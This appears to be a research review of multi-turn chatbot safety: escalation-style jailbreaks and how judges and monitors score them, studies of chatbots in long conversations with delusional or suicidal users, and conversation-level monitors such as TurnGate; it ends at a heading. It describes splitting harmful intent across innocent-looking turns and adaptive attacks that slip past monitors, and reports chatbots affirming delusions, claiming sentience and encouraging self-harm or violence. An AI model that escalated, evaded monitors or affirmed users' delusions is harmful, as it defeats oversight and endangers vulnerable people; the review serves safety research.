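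Judging every response has the opposite weakness, because false alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do for streaming monitors. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations would count as successful attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker that stops as soon as a judge reports success may stop at a false alarm, which inflates the success rate if the same judge gives the final score.

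The seven-turn attacker provides some of the most useful evidence on timing because it always completed its script. It got a harmful response within three turns for 75.3% of the requests and within seven turns for 83.8%, so about 90% of its successful attacks had succeeded by the third turn. For requests that had not yet produced a harmful response, these rates are equivalent to a 37% chance of success at each of the first three turns and a 10% chance at each of the next four. As in *ADVERSA*, first successes declined too much for the shrinking number of remaining requests alone to explain.

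The lower chance of success in later turns is probably due in part to differences in how hard the requests are. Feng, Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker that decided when to stop. Its successful attacks took an average of 2.4 turns for requests that worked against all six models in this comparison, and 3.7 turns for the requests in the 159-request set that worked against the fewest models. Requests still unanswered after three turns are therefore likely to be harder than average, so the lower chance of success does not show that later turns are themselves safer.

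The definition of success also affects the timing. Feng, Liu and colleagues trained several versions of their attacker, varying how harmful a response had to be to count as a success. With a threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker finished in an average of 1.02 turns, compared with 2.47 turns at a threshold of 0.95. A partly harmful first response was enough to end the attack at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

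Judges can differ by at least as much. When Song and colleagues ran their scripted attacks against a small DeepSeek model, one judge model rated 83.3% of them successful and another only 26.6%. Franco found that about a fifth of a sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1 began with refusing, cautious or educational language but then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that read only the opening could mistake such a response for a refusal and record the first success at a later turn, or not at all.

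## Whether escalation, length or repeated tries makes later turns riskier

Most first successes come in early turns, but attacks that continue over several turns usually succeed more often overall than a single message. There are three main explanations. One is escalation, in which earlier messages prepare the model for a request it would have refused at the start, so their order matters. Another is length, since the model may become less likely to refuse as the conversation grows, whatever the earlier messages contain. The third is repeated tries, since each turn gives the attacker another chance. One attack can involve all three, but each explanation predicts a different pattern of risk across turns.

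| Explanation | Turn risk | Same request in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Low at first, then high once the harmful request arrives | Usually fails without the earlier turns |
| Length | Rises with every turn, even after harmless talk | Fails more often than it would late in a long conversation |
| Repeated tries | Stays flat, or falls as easier requests succeed and drop out | Several new conversations work as well as one long one |

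### What repeated tries alone could produce

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports that automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Repeated tries alone could therefore explain the increase, so it is not strong evidence that conversation weakens the model's safety training.

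The result is very different if some requests never succeed. The table compares two cases with the same success rate on the first try.

| Tries | Every request succeeds 35% of the time | Half succeed 70% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 82.1% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 49.9% |

If first tries succeed 35% of the time on average, five independent tries will succeed at least once for at most 88% of requests. That share is lower if some requests are harder than others, because extra tries add little for easy requests and rarely work on hard ones. The conversation may therefore have added nothing to the 86% that Reddy and colleagues observed, or it may have added 36 percentage points if the second case is closer to the truth.

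Distinguishing these possibilities requires a resampling baseline. For each request, the same attacker would write five messages and send each in a new conversation, and the same judge would check whether any of them worked. The attacker, but not the target, should see the earlier refusals, as in Franco's refinement attacks on Claude models. If the five-turn conversation still succeeded more often, the difference would come from the history that the target can see.

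According to an earlier analysis cited in *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), attacks that keep asking directly often gain little more than repeated single-turn sampling would, and multi-turn evaluation can introduce additional judging errors.

### Persistence compared with escalation

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of multi-turn attacks, compared three ways of making the same 100 harmful requests. The first was a single direct request. The second was persistence, in which the attacker reworded the request after each refusal, up to ten times. In the third, the conversation started with safe, related topics and gradually became more sensitive over up to ten turns. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored at least one response 4 or 5 out of 5.

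The last column below is a calculation from the direct rate. It shows the most that ten independent tries could produce.

| Target model | Direct request | Persistence | Gradual escalation | Ten independent tries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

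Persistence added 2 to 6 percentage points to the direct rate, while escalation added 39 to 62. This is strong evidence against the idea that any long conversation substantially weakens a model's refusals. It also shows that tries within one conversation are far from independent. Each refusal becomes part of the model's context, which probably makes another refusal more likely.

How much an early refusal matters depends on the model. He et al. found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still succeed after a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

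The comparison does not rule out that repeated tries in new conversations would work as well as escalation. On three of the four models, escalation stayed below the limit for ten independent tries, and on the fourth it exceeded that limit by only four requests in 100. Real requests vary in difficulty, so ten new conversations would probably fall well short of the limit, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

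A persistent attacker's conversation also fills with refusals, while a gradual attacker's fills with helpful answers. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of rising sensitivity from the effect of several earlier turns of cooperation by the model.

The size of escalation's advantage also depends on the judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the same escalation method with 159 harmful requests. The method succeeded against GPT-4o 86.8% of the time according to its own judge, but only 17.6% of the time when three judges had to agree. On the other three models tested, the rate fell by 59 to 69 percentage points. Li and colleagues used a different judge and different requests, so their rates may be less inflated, and a stricter judge might also lower the rates for direct requests and persistence.

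### Changing the order of the messages

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed what came before the final request. They used 50 harmful requests and a set of preparatory questions that other researchers had graded for maliciousness. The questions became steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order.

| Target model | Steadily rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
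|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Average | 89% | 77% | 60% |

Li and colleagues' results include three ties, although they write that the rising order was the most successful on every model. On both Vicuna models, mild questions worked just as well as the rising order. The clearest support for escalation comes from Llama-3, where the rising order succeeded in 41 of 50 cases, compared with 23 for mild questions and 24 for random order.

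Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Li and colleagues later tested several patterns of escalation on the same models. The evenly rising pattern, which appears to match the first column above, ended at 68% for Llama-3, down from 82%, and at 96% for ChatGLM, up from 74%. These changes of 14 and 22 percentage points are larger than many of the gaps in the table.

The mild questions provide some evidence about length, because they lengthened the conversation without escalating it. They still led to a high success rate, but they were mildly malicious themselves and may have prepared the model for the final request. Neither experiment ran a cleaner test, which would put different amounts of harmless, unrelated conversation before the same request.

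The later experiment also shows that the timing of harm varies between models. With evenly rising steps, Vicuna-7B gave harmful responses to 98% of the requests in the first round. Llama-3 was more resistant, and its harmful responses came late, as expected if escalation makes later turns riskier. Its rate was 0% in the first round, 2% in the second, 60% in the third and 68% in the fourth. The average for all seven models rose from 43% to 90%.

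Song and colleagues found a larger advantage for longer scripts, but length may not be the cause here either. They grouped the scripts by how many turns a successful attack had required, so if harder requests needed more turns, single messages would do worse in the groups with longer scripts.

### How much of the success comes from searching

A multi-turn attacker can retry a failed message, return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again with a new plan. Each option gives the attacker more tries, but a count of turns in the final conversation leaves out the discarded tries.

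Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran five published attack methods against four models with two budgets. The larger budget followed each method's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The three methods that relied most on restarting, backtracking or switching plans lost between 12 and 36 percentage points under the smaller budget. The other two, which both escalate gradually, changed by between −7.5 and +5.0 points.

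For the first three methods, much of the reported success therefore came from searching. The two gradual methods depended less on search, but this doesn't establish that escalation caused their success. *MT-JailBench* has no single-message condition, so we can't tell how well the same attackers would have done without a conversation. One of the gradual methods was also the one whose success rate fell sharply when three judges had to agree.

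The other gradual method did better, succeeding 67.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5 with the small budget and three judges. Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced its components one at a time with those of the other methods. Changing how it wrote messages reduced success the most, while changing its rules for revising messages and retrying had moderate effects. The two methods that wrote the most effective messages both took the target's earlier responses into account. This suggests that a conversation helps an attacker partly by providing information, which the attacker could also use in a new conversation.

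Repeating whole conversations also produced more successes. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran two methods up to 15 times, dropping each request once it succeeded. One method followed a single fixed plan, with random variation in the messages, and the other used a different plan each time. The fixed-plan method reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the varied-plan method eventually matched it. Some requests never succeeded in 15 runs, so the assumption that every request has the same chance of success is clearly wrong.

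This experiment comes closest of these to a resampling baseline, but each try was a full conversation. A comparison between one conversation of several turns and the same number of separate messages is still missing.

### Turns that prepare harm and turns that deliver it

If escalation works, a harmless turn can still contribute to later harm. He et al. distinguish preparatory turns, which make the later harmful response possible, from the turn that delivers it. A judge that scores each response separately would detect only the delivering turn.

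To identify preparatory turns, they removed one earlier turn at a time from successful attacks and had the target model respond again to the attacker's unchanged final message. The new response was safe in 47.1% of cases, so the removed turn had apparently been necessary, and still harmful in the rest. They also tested failed attacks, where removing a turn made the final response harmful in 5.9% of cases, so those turns had apparently helped the model refuse.

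By this measure, about half of the earlier turns in a successful attack were unnecessary. He et al. describe the test as an approximation, partly because it replaces each removed turn with a note, which could affect the response. Removing turns one at a time can also underestimate their importance. If two turns both make the final request look legitimate, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would lead to a refusal.

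The attackers' messages also changed during successful attacks. The table shows the share of these messages that a guard model rated unsafe when given each one without the target's response.

| Target model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 34% | 56% | 61% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 7% | 18% | 26% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 38% | 41% | 55% | 47% |

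These figures describe one trained attacker's messages, not the harmfulness of the responses. They fit the prediction that escalation puts the explicit request late in the conversation. But more than half of the fifth messages sent to gpt-oss-20b were still not rated unsafe, so even the message that makes the request may not look dangerous without its context.

He and colleagues also used the distinction to train a Qwen model to resist attacks. Training on both kinds of turn reduced the success rate of their own attack from 87.8% to 9.4%. Training without the preparatory turns reduced it to 10.1%, which is one more successful request out of 159. In this test, nearly all the protection against that attack came from training on the delivering turns. Monitoring for preparation is a different problem, because the monitor has to recognise it before the harmful response arrives.

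### After the first harmful response

*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the user continues after the first attack. It tested 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. The first message made one of 320 harmful requests, using one of four single-message attack methods. The second was either an unrelated harmful request or, if the first attack had succeeded, a follow-up on the same subject.

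The first turn succeeded 38% to 46% of the time on average, depending on the attack method. Related follow-ups got a harmful response 53% to 65% of the time. The rates varied widely between models and were only 10% to 18% for Claude 3 Sonnet, so one harmful response did not always lead to another.

The rates for related follow-ups are hard to compare with the first-turn rates. A different judge scored the follow-ups, and it counted responses with only moderate safety concerns as harmful. But some of the follow-up questions, such as how to prevent copyright infringement, called for harmless answers.

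Unrelated requests succeeded less often, in 20% to 29% of cases on average. These figures include conversations where the first attack failed. In a separate table, Yang, Xiao and colleagues report that about 10% of second turns succeeded after a first-turn failure, with averages for individual models ranging from under 2% to about 25%.

The paper does not say what these percentages are shares of, but the rate after a failure appears to be a share of only the follow-ups to failed first attacks. For Claude 3 Sonnet and one attack method, only one of the 320 first attacks succeeded, so 3,190 of the 3,200 follow-ups came after a failure. The paper gives an overall second-turn rate of 2.56% and a rate after a failure of 2.57%, which match 82 harmful responses divided by 3,200 and by 3,190.

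On that reading, we can also calculate the rate after a success. For the attack method with the highest average success in the first turn, unrelated requests got a harmful response about 37% of the time after a first success and 9% after a failure, averaged over the models. The rate was higher after a success than after a failure for all 15 models. The successful attack text remains in the context, so it may affect later responses. The first harmful answer could also make another more likely, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

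The rate of harmful responses rose more sharply in longer conversations, but only for two Llama 2 models. Fewer than 4% of their second responses were harmful, compared with 67% to 80% of their third, fourth and fifth. The later rates seem to include only conversations in which the model had already answered the second harmful question. If so, most of the increase comes from this selection, and it does not show that an average conversation becomes much riskier at the third turn.

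The second-turn successes after a failure are also hard to interpret. Yang, Xiao and colleagues asked those questions without a new attack, and some of the models might have answered them in a new conversation anyway. Without a test of that, the 10% figure does not show whether a failed first attack makes a later success more likely.

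## Long conversations without an attacker

A conversation can also turn harmful when nobody is trying to get past the model's safety training. An early case came in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot argued with users and claimed to be sentient. According to MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT powered Bing now has conversation length limit*, Microsoft thought 15 or more questions could be too much for the chatbot. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes the company's explanation that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

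Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. A few days later it raised the limits to six and 60, My TechDecisions reported. The limits prevented long sessions, but they do not measure how much riskier those sessions were.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might at first point a user who mentions suicide to a hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Turn risk would then be rising over the conversation.

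OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Determining whether reliability falls with length would also require a rate for short conversations with similar users. The same article reports that the share of acceptable responses on suicide rose from 77% to 91% between model versions, but this does not compare early turns with late ones. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes intended to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually.

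### Simulated users over many turns

Several research groups have tested how chatbots respond to users with delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played users who believed in conspiracies, showed signs of psychosis or mania, or explored pseudoscience. Two research assistants and a GPT-5 model graded the responses.

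In the ordinary chat interface, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased through the conversation and peaked near the end.

Each of these curves is based on only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). The simulated user also reacted to what each model wrote, so by the later turns the two models were no longer answering the same messages. If a model had calmed the user early, there would have been less need to refer the user to help later. The results also depended on the interface. ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the programming interface that most researchers use.

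To keep the conversations from diverging, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one per day, to 15 models. The fictional user starts with work stress and a question about online tracking, then gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated each response for clinical framing, the extent to which it treated the user's statements as possible symptoms. The last column of the table shows the number of days on which a model advised the user to limit or stop talking to chatbots.

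| Models | First clinical framing | Stable clinical framing | Days with advice to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3–6 | Days 5–10 | 23–28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | Days 21 and 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Haiku 3.5; GPT-4o | Days 21–24 | Days 22–27 | 1–9 |
| Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 0 and 2 |
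| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Eleven models became better at recognising the problem as the script went on, although Claude Opus 3 kept wavering. The other four models' recognition scores stayed level while the user deteriorated. Recognition did not always lead to protective advice. GPT-5.1 Instant treated the user as unwell from day 21 onward but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help only once, on day 3.

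Earlier recognition is not always better, because the first messages describe ordinary worries. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as a patient and telling him to step back as early as day 3. The opposite failure, engaging naively on day 20, is easier to call harmful.

The script does not show that conversation length caused any of these changes, because the messages also become more alarming every day. Six models first adopted a clinical framing between days 21 and 26, which suggests that the messages had become hard to misread by then. Sending the day-21 message in a new conversation would have tested this. The 12-turn scripts in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) have the same problem. Early delusions appear in turns 4 to 6 and firmer ones in turns 7 to 9, so a change in a model's responses could come from either the turn number or the delusion.

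### Logs from people who came to harm

Real conversations have the same problem, but they show what simulations may not capture. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A Gemini model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of content, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 77.9% of a test sample. On average, 21.2% of the chatbot messages in a participant's logs claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient.

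Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. The first 14 messages of all 4,761 conversations add up to at most 66,654, or 17% of the total, so at least 83% of messages came after the 14th in their conversation. Even if a chatbot gave problematic responses at a constant rate, most of them would have come after the 14th message.

Moore and colleagues also measured how much of the conversation remained after each kind of message. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. This mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. If a conversation has N messages and a fraction f of them has passed, N(1 − f) remain, so comparing the remainder at the same f is nearly the same as comparing the total length, N.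 The calculation therefore cannot show that romantic messages keep people talking. The researchers accept that such messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

A separate analysis covers only the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. In those messages, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Some of this may reflect conversations that were romantic throughout, but it is consistent with a model that needs only a few messages, not hundreds, to follow the user's lead.

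The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It encouraged violence in response to about a third of the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, according to two passages in the paper, but another passage gives the figure as 17%. The lower figure may be a mix-up, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

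These rates combine early and late disclosures and depend on very few people. Only three participants wrote five or more messages about suicide or self-harm, and two wrote that many about violence. Everyone in the study had come to harm, so the logs cannot show how many equally long conversations went well.

### Where harm falls in ordinary use

Most ordinary conversations are much shorter than those in the logs from harmed users, which averaged 82 messages. In 2023, Microsoft reported that the vast majority of Bing users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, or roughly 25 turns. Bing was a search product, so people may talk for longer with a general assistant or a companion chatbot.

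Late turns can be much riskier than early ones and still produce less harm, because so few conversations reach them. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations reach turn 25, and the chance of a harmful response is 0.1% at the first turn and 1% at the 25th. The first turn produces 100 harmful responses and the 25th produces 10. All the later turns together could still produce more than the first, depending on how quickly conversations end and how quickly the risk rises. Even if most harm across a service comes early, nearly all the harmful responses would come late for someone who talks to a chatbot for hundreds of turns at a time, and such users may be the ones harmed most.

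For public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, turn risk is also a better measure than a raw count of flagged responses by turn, which would be skewed towards early turns. Turn risk can still reflect differences between people who stop and those who continue. These collections can also include deliberate attempts to provoke harmful responses, which a study of ordinary use would need to separate out.

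### Whether the history itself changes the response

A model that has agreed with a user for 100 messages has those agreements in its context, which may make it more likely to agree again, just as the opening of a response influences the rest. But people who talk for that long may also be lonelier or more distressed than those who stop after five messages, or they may prefer topics that chatbots handle badly. To separate these explanations, researchers need to control what the model reads.

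| What the researchers change | What they keep the same | What a different response would show |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the earlier conversation the model receives | The user's latest message | The history matters, through its length or its content |
| The topic of the earlier conversation | The latest message and the length of the history | The content of the history matters |
| Whether the model's earlier responses are harmful or safe | All of the user's messages and the length of the history | The model's earlier agreement matters |

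Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, used the first design. One researcher played a vulnerable user who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant wrote the chatbot's side. The conversation had 116 turns (apparently counting each message as a turn) and about 30,000 tokens. Five models then received the same 16 test prompts with either no history, the first 50 turns, or all 116 turns. Human raters scored the responses for risk and safety.

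The riskier models, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to get worse as the conversation history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. These two often drew on the relationship they had built with the user, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that the user would not feel betrayed by the change.

Because the prompts were the same at every length, the changes must have come from the conversation history rather than from differences between users. But the longer history was also more delusional. By its end, the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious, and the user believed he could edit reality. Some models may therefore have become safer with a longer history because it contained clearer warning signs. All the results also come from one invented conversation.

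*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to real conversations, using 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 people in the chat logs described above. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one response, which GPT-5.1 judged for 16 behaviours. The new responses never became part of the conversation, so every model received the same history.

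For GPT-5.4 alone, they also varied how much conversation came before each stretch, up to 400 extra messages. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with no extra messages and 41.1% of the time with 350. Any response that the judge did not rate as discouraging self-harm counted as a failure, though some of the users' messages in these stretches may not have called for discouragement.

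The two percentages may also describe different conversations. The 30.0% matches GPT-5.4's result for the full set of stretches, but a stretch could count towards the 41.1% only if 350 messages came before it. That excludes shorter conversations, so differences between people who talk briefly and people who talk at length may again affect the comparison. The full self-harm set had only 40 stretches, from six people. Using the same stretches at every length avoids this problem. Moore and colleagues include such a version for delusional responses and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

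They also tried to separate the length of the history from the model's earlier behaviour. For each category of behaviour, they fitted the equation

y = α + β₁(N / 100) + β₂(p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, N is the number of extra messages, and p is the share of earlier chatbot responses that showed the behaviour. The constant α is a baseline and ε is the part the equation does not explain. The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same. If earlier bad responses fully explained the effect of extra messages, β₁ would be close to zero.

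Longer conversation history had a detectable effect on GPT-5.4's responses in three of the five categories. Each 100 extra messages raised the rate of romantic, friendly or similar relationship claims by about 6 percentage points and the rate of delusional responses by about 4 points, and lowered the rate of discouraging violence or self-harm by about 4 points. The effects on flattery and on actively facilitating violence or self-harm were indistinguishable from zero.

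This is the most direct attempt among these studies to separate the explanations, but the equation controls for only one feature of the history. The extra messages also contain the user's words, which may have been distressed or delusional, and other kinds of chatbot behaviour not included in p. The remaining effect could come from any of these or from length itself. The regression also has the same problem with shorter conversations, because it includes only stretches with enough earlier messages.

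The two replay studies had different results for OpenAI's recent models. GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history in one, and GPT-5.4 became less safe in several ways in the other. The studies differ in their models, measures and conversation histories. The invented conversation builds to an obvious crisis, while many of the real ones may give the model fewer clear warnings. Clearer warnings would also explain why most models in the 30-day script improved as the user's condition became more obvious.

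Both replay studies used chatbot messages that may have come from a different model than the one being tested. Moore and colleagues note that another model's words could push the tested model into a state it would never reach by itself. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original conversations, it gave delusional responses 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. They expected a gap because they had chosen stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, and a rerun would not repeat every bad response. ChatGPT's memory of other conversations and its hidden instructions could also have contributed.

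Other studies have some features of a cleaner test. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds simulated users from the Reddit posts of matched groups of people and has them talk to three models. This reduces the differences between people, but the simulated users still react to the model, so each conversation develops differently. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compare regular reminders to stay grounded in reality with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. Their 27 conversations have 12 turns each, but the judges score each conversation as a whole, so the scores cannot show at which turn a problem began.

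The most direct way to test self-agreement is to remove the model's own responses from the history and keep the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) does this but measures the quality of responses, not their safety. A Claude model also checked 150 WildChat conversations and found that earlier responses interfered with later ones in about 14% of turns. In one example, a model invented a fact about a novel and carried it into later turns. The same process could carry a delusional claim forward. Neither replay study removed the chatbot's earlier responses or replaced them with safe ones, so it remains unknown how much of the change comes from the model's own agreement.

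Whether chatbots respond worse in long conversations is also a separate question from whether they make people ill. A replay cannot answer the second question because the user's messages stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause the condition. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported in October 2025. Nicholls and colleagues caution that it is not yet possible to tell which cases chatbots caused, which they worsened and which would have occurred anyway.

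## How well monitors follow harm across turns

A message-level monitor scores each message or response without using the rest of the conversation. This works when one message contains the whole harmful request, but a user can also divide the request among messages that each look harmless. For example, a burglar might ask, over three turns, how pin-tumbler locks work, how to tell from the street that a house is empty, and how quickly police respond to burglar alarms. A nervous homeowner might ask any of these questions. The monitor gives each question the same score whoever asks it, so no threshold can block the burglar's questions without also blocking the homeowner's.

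Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that attacks can get past turn-level moderation by spreading unsafe intent across a dialogue. A conversation-level monitor reads the exchange so far to catch such attacks. The earlier turns provide more evidence of unsafe intent but don't prove it, since a homeowner could ask all three questions.

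Monitors that follow harm across turns differ in what they read and when they act. The defence in *THRD* (2026) judges the user's cumulative intent from the ordered conversation history. Sometimes, such as when the risk appears moderate or the conversation is in its late stages, it also rates whether the model's response could help with later harm. It does this after the user has received the response and uses the rating at the next turn, on the reasoning that one partly helpful response is rarely a complete violation. The rating therefore comes too late to block a response that supplies the last information the user needs to cause harm.

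### The turn that completes the harm

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called TurnGate that checks each response before the user sees it. TurnGate reads the earlier conversation, the user's new message and the pending response, then either lets the response through or replaces it with a refusal. In their tests, a refusal also ended the conversation.

The aim is to block the response that would complete a harmful purpose, and none before it. Let g be the purpose and xₜ everything the monitor can read at turn t. Shen and colleagues define Suff(xₜ, g) as 1 if this information would be enough for a capable person to carry out g, and 0 otherwise. The turn to block is

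t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}

The onset of harm in a conversation is the turn t* at which the user first has enough information to do harm, even if the response at t* would look harmless alone. If the conversation never reaches that point, t* is infinite and the monitor should pass everything. The onset depends on the model's responses as well as the user's messages, because two users can send identical messages and only the one who receives detailed answers may end up with that information.

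TurnGate does not know g when it is in use. The purpose serves only to label the training data, which Shen and colleagues produced as follows:

1. An automated attacker pursued 400 harmful purposes in chemistry and cybersecurity, changing its questions when the model refused or gave an unhelpful answer.
2. After each response, a judge model checked whether the conversation now contained enough information for the purpose. The conversation ended at the first turn where it did, and that turn became t*.
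3. The researchers repeated this 20 times per purpose, which gave 8,000 harmful conversations.
4. They generated another 8,000 conversations from 400 harmless requests with similar technical vocabulary.

The researchers discarded harmful conversations with only one turn, so the dataset cannot show how often harm is complete after the first turn. The labels are also only as accurate as the judge. If the judge recognises a turn late that harm is complete, a monitor that blocks at the right moment will appear to have blocked too early.

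TurnGate is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained first on the labelled turns and then with rewards that depended on timing. It was rewarded for passing responses before t* and blocking at t*, and penalized for missing t* or blocking a harmless conversation. The table gives results for conversations based on purposes and requests absent from the training data.

| Monitor | Blocked at t* | Blocked earlier | Never blocked | Harmless conversations blocked |
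|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 model trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 reading only the user's messages | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading messages and responses | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, full-text version | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

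TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations, about half of them before t*. Its average timing error was 1.02 turns, apparently counting only the conversations it blocked. If so, the early blocks came about two turns before t* on average. They still prevented the harm, but blocking on incomplete evidence probably also contributes to TurnGate's false alarms, which ended one in six harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues chose those harmless conversations to resemble attacks, so the false-alarm rate should be lower for ordinary users.

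The two guard models missed most attacks even though they received the whole history along with the latest message and response. Access to the full conversation is therefore not enough if a model has learned mainly to recognise harmful content in one place. A monitor trained on whole-conversation labels missed few attacks but blocked 39.1% of the harmless conversations, because nothing in its training showed when a conversation became harmful.

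The comparison between two versions of a GPT-5.2 monitor does not establish Shen and colleagues' claim that a monitor needs to see the model's responses. The version that read only the user's messages missed far fewer attacks than the one that also read the responses, but it blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The two versions had different instructions, so one may just have had a lower threshold for blocking. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without the responses.

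In one of the paper's examples, monitors reacted differently to a harmless three-turn conversation about the sociology of drug trafficking. Qwen3Guard blocked the first response, the GPT-5.2 monitor that saw only the user's messages blocked the second, and the other GPT-5.2 monitor blocked the third. TurnGate passed all three. In the paper's harmful example, only TurnGate blocked at the correct turn, but the user stated the criminal purpose openly in that turn, so the example barely tests whether monitors can detect hidden intent.

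TurnGate did worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When trained only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for a version trained on chemistry. An attacker that could adapt to TurnGate's blocks succeeded for 26% of harmful purposes with five attempts and for almost 68% with 25.

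### Early warning from the first turns

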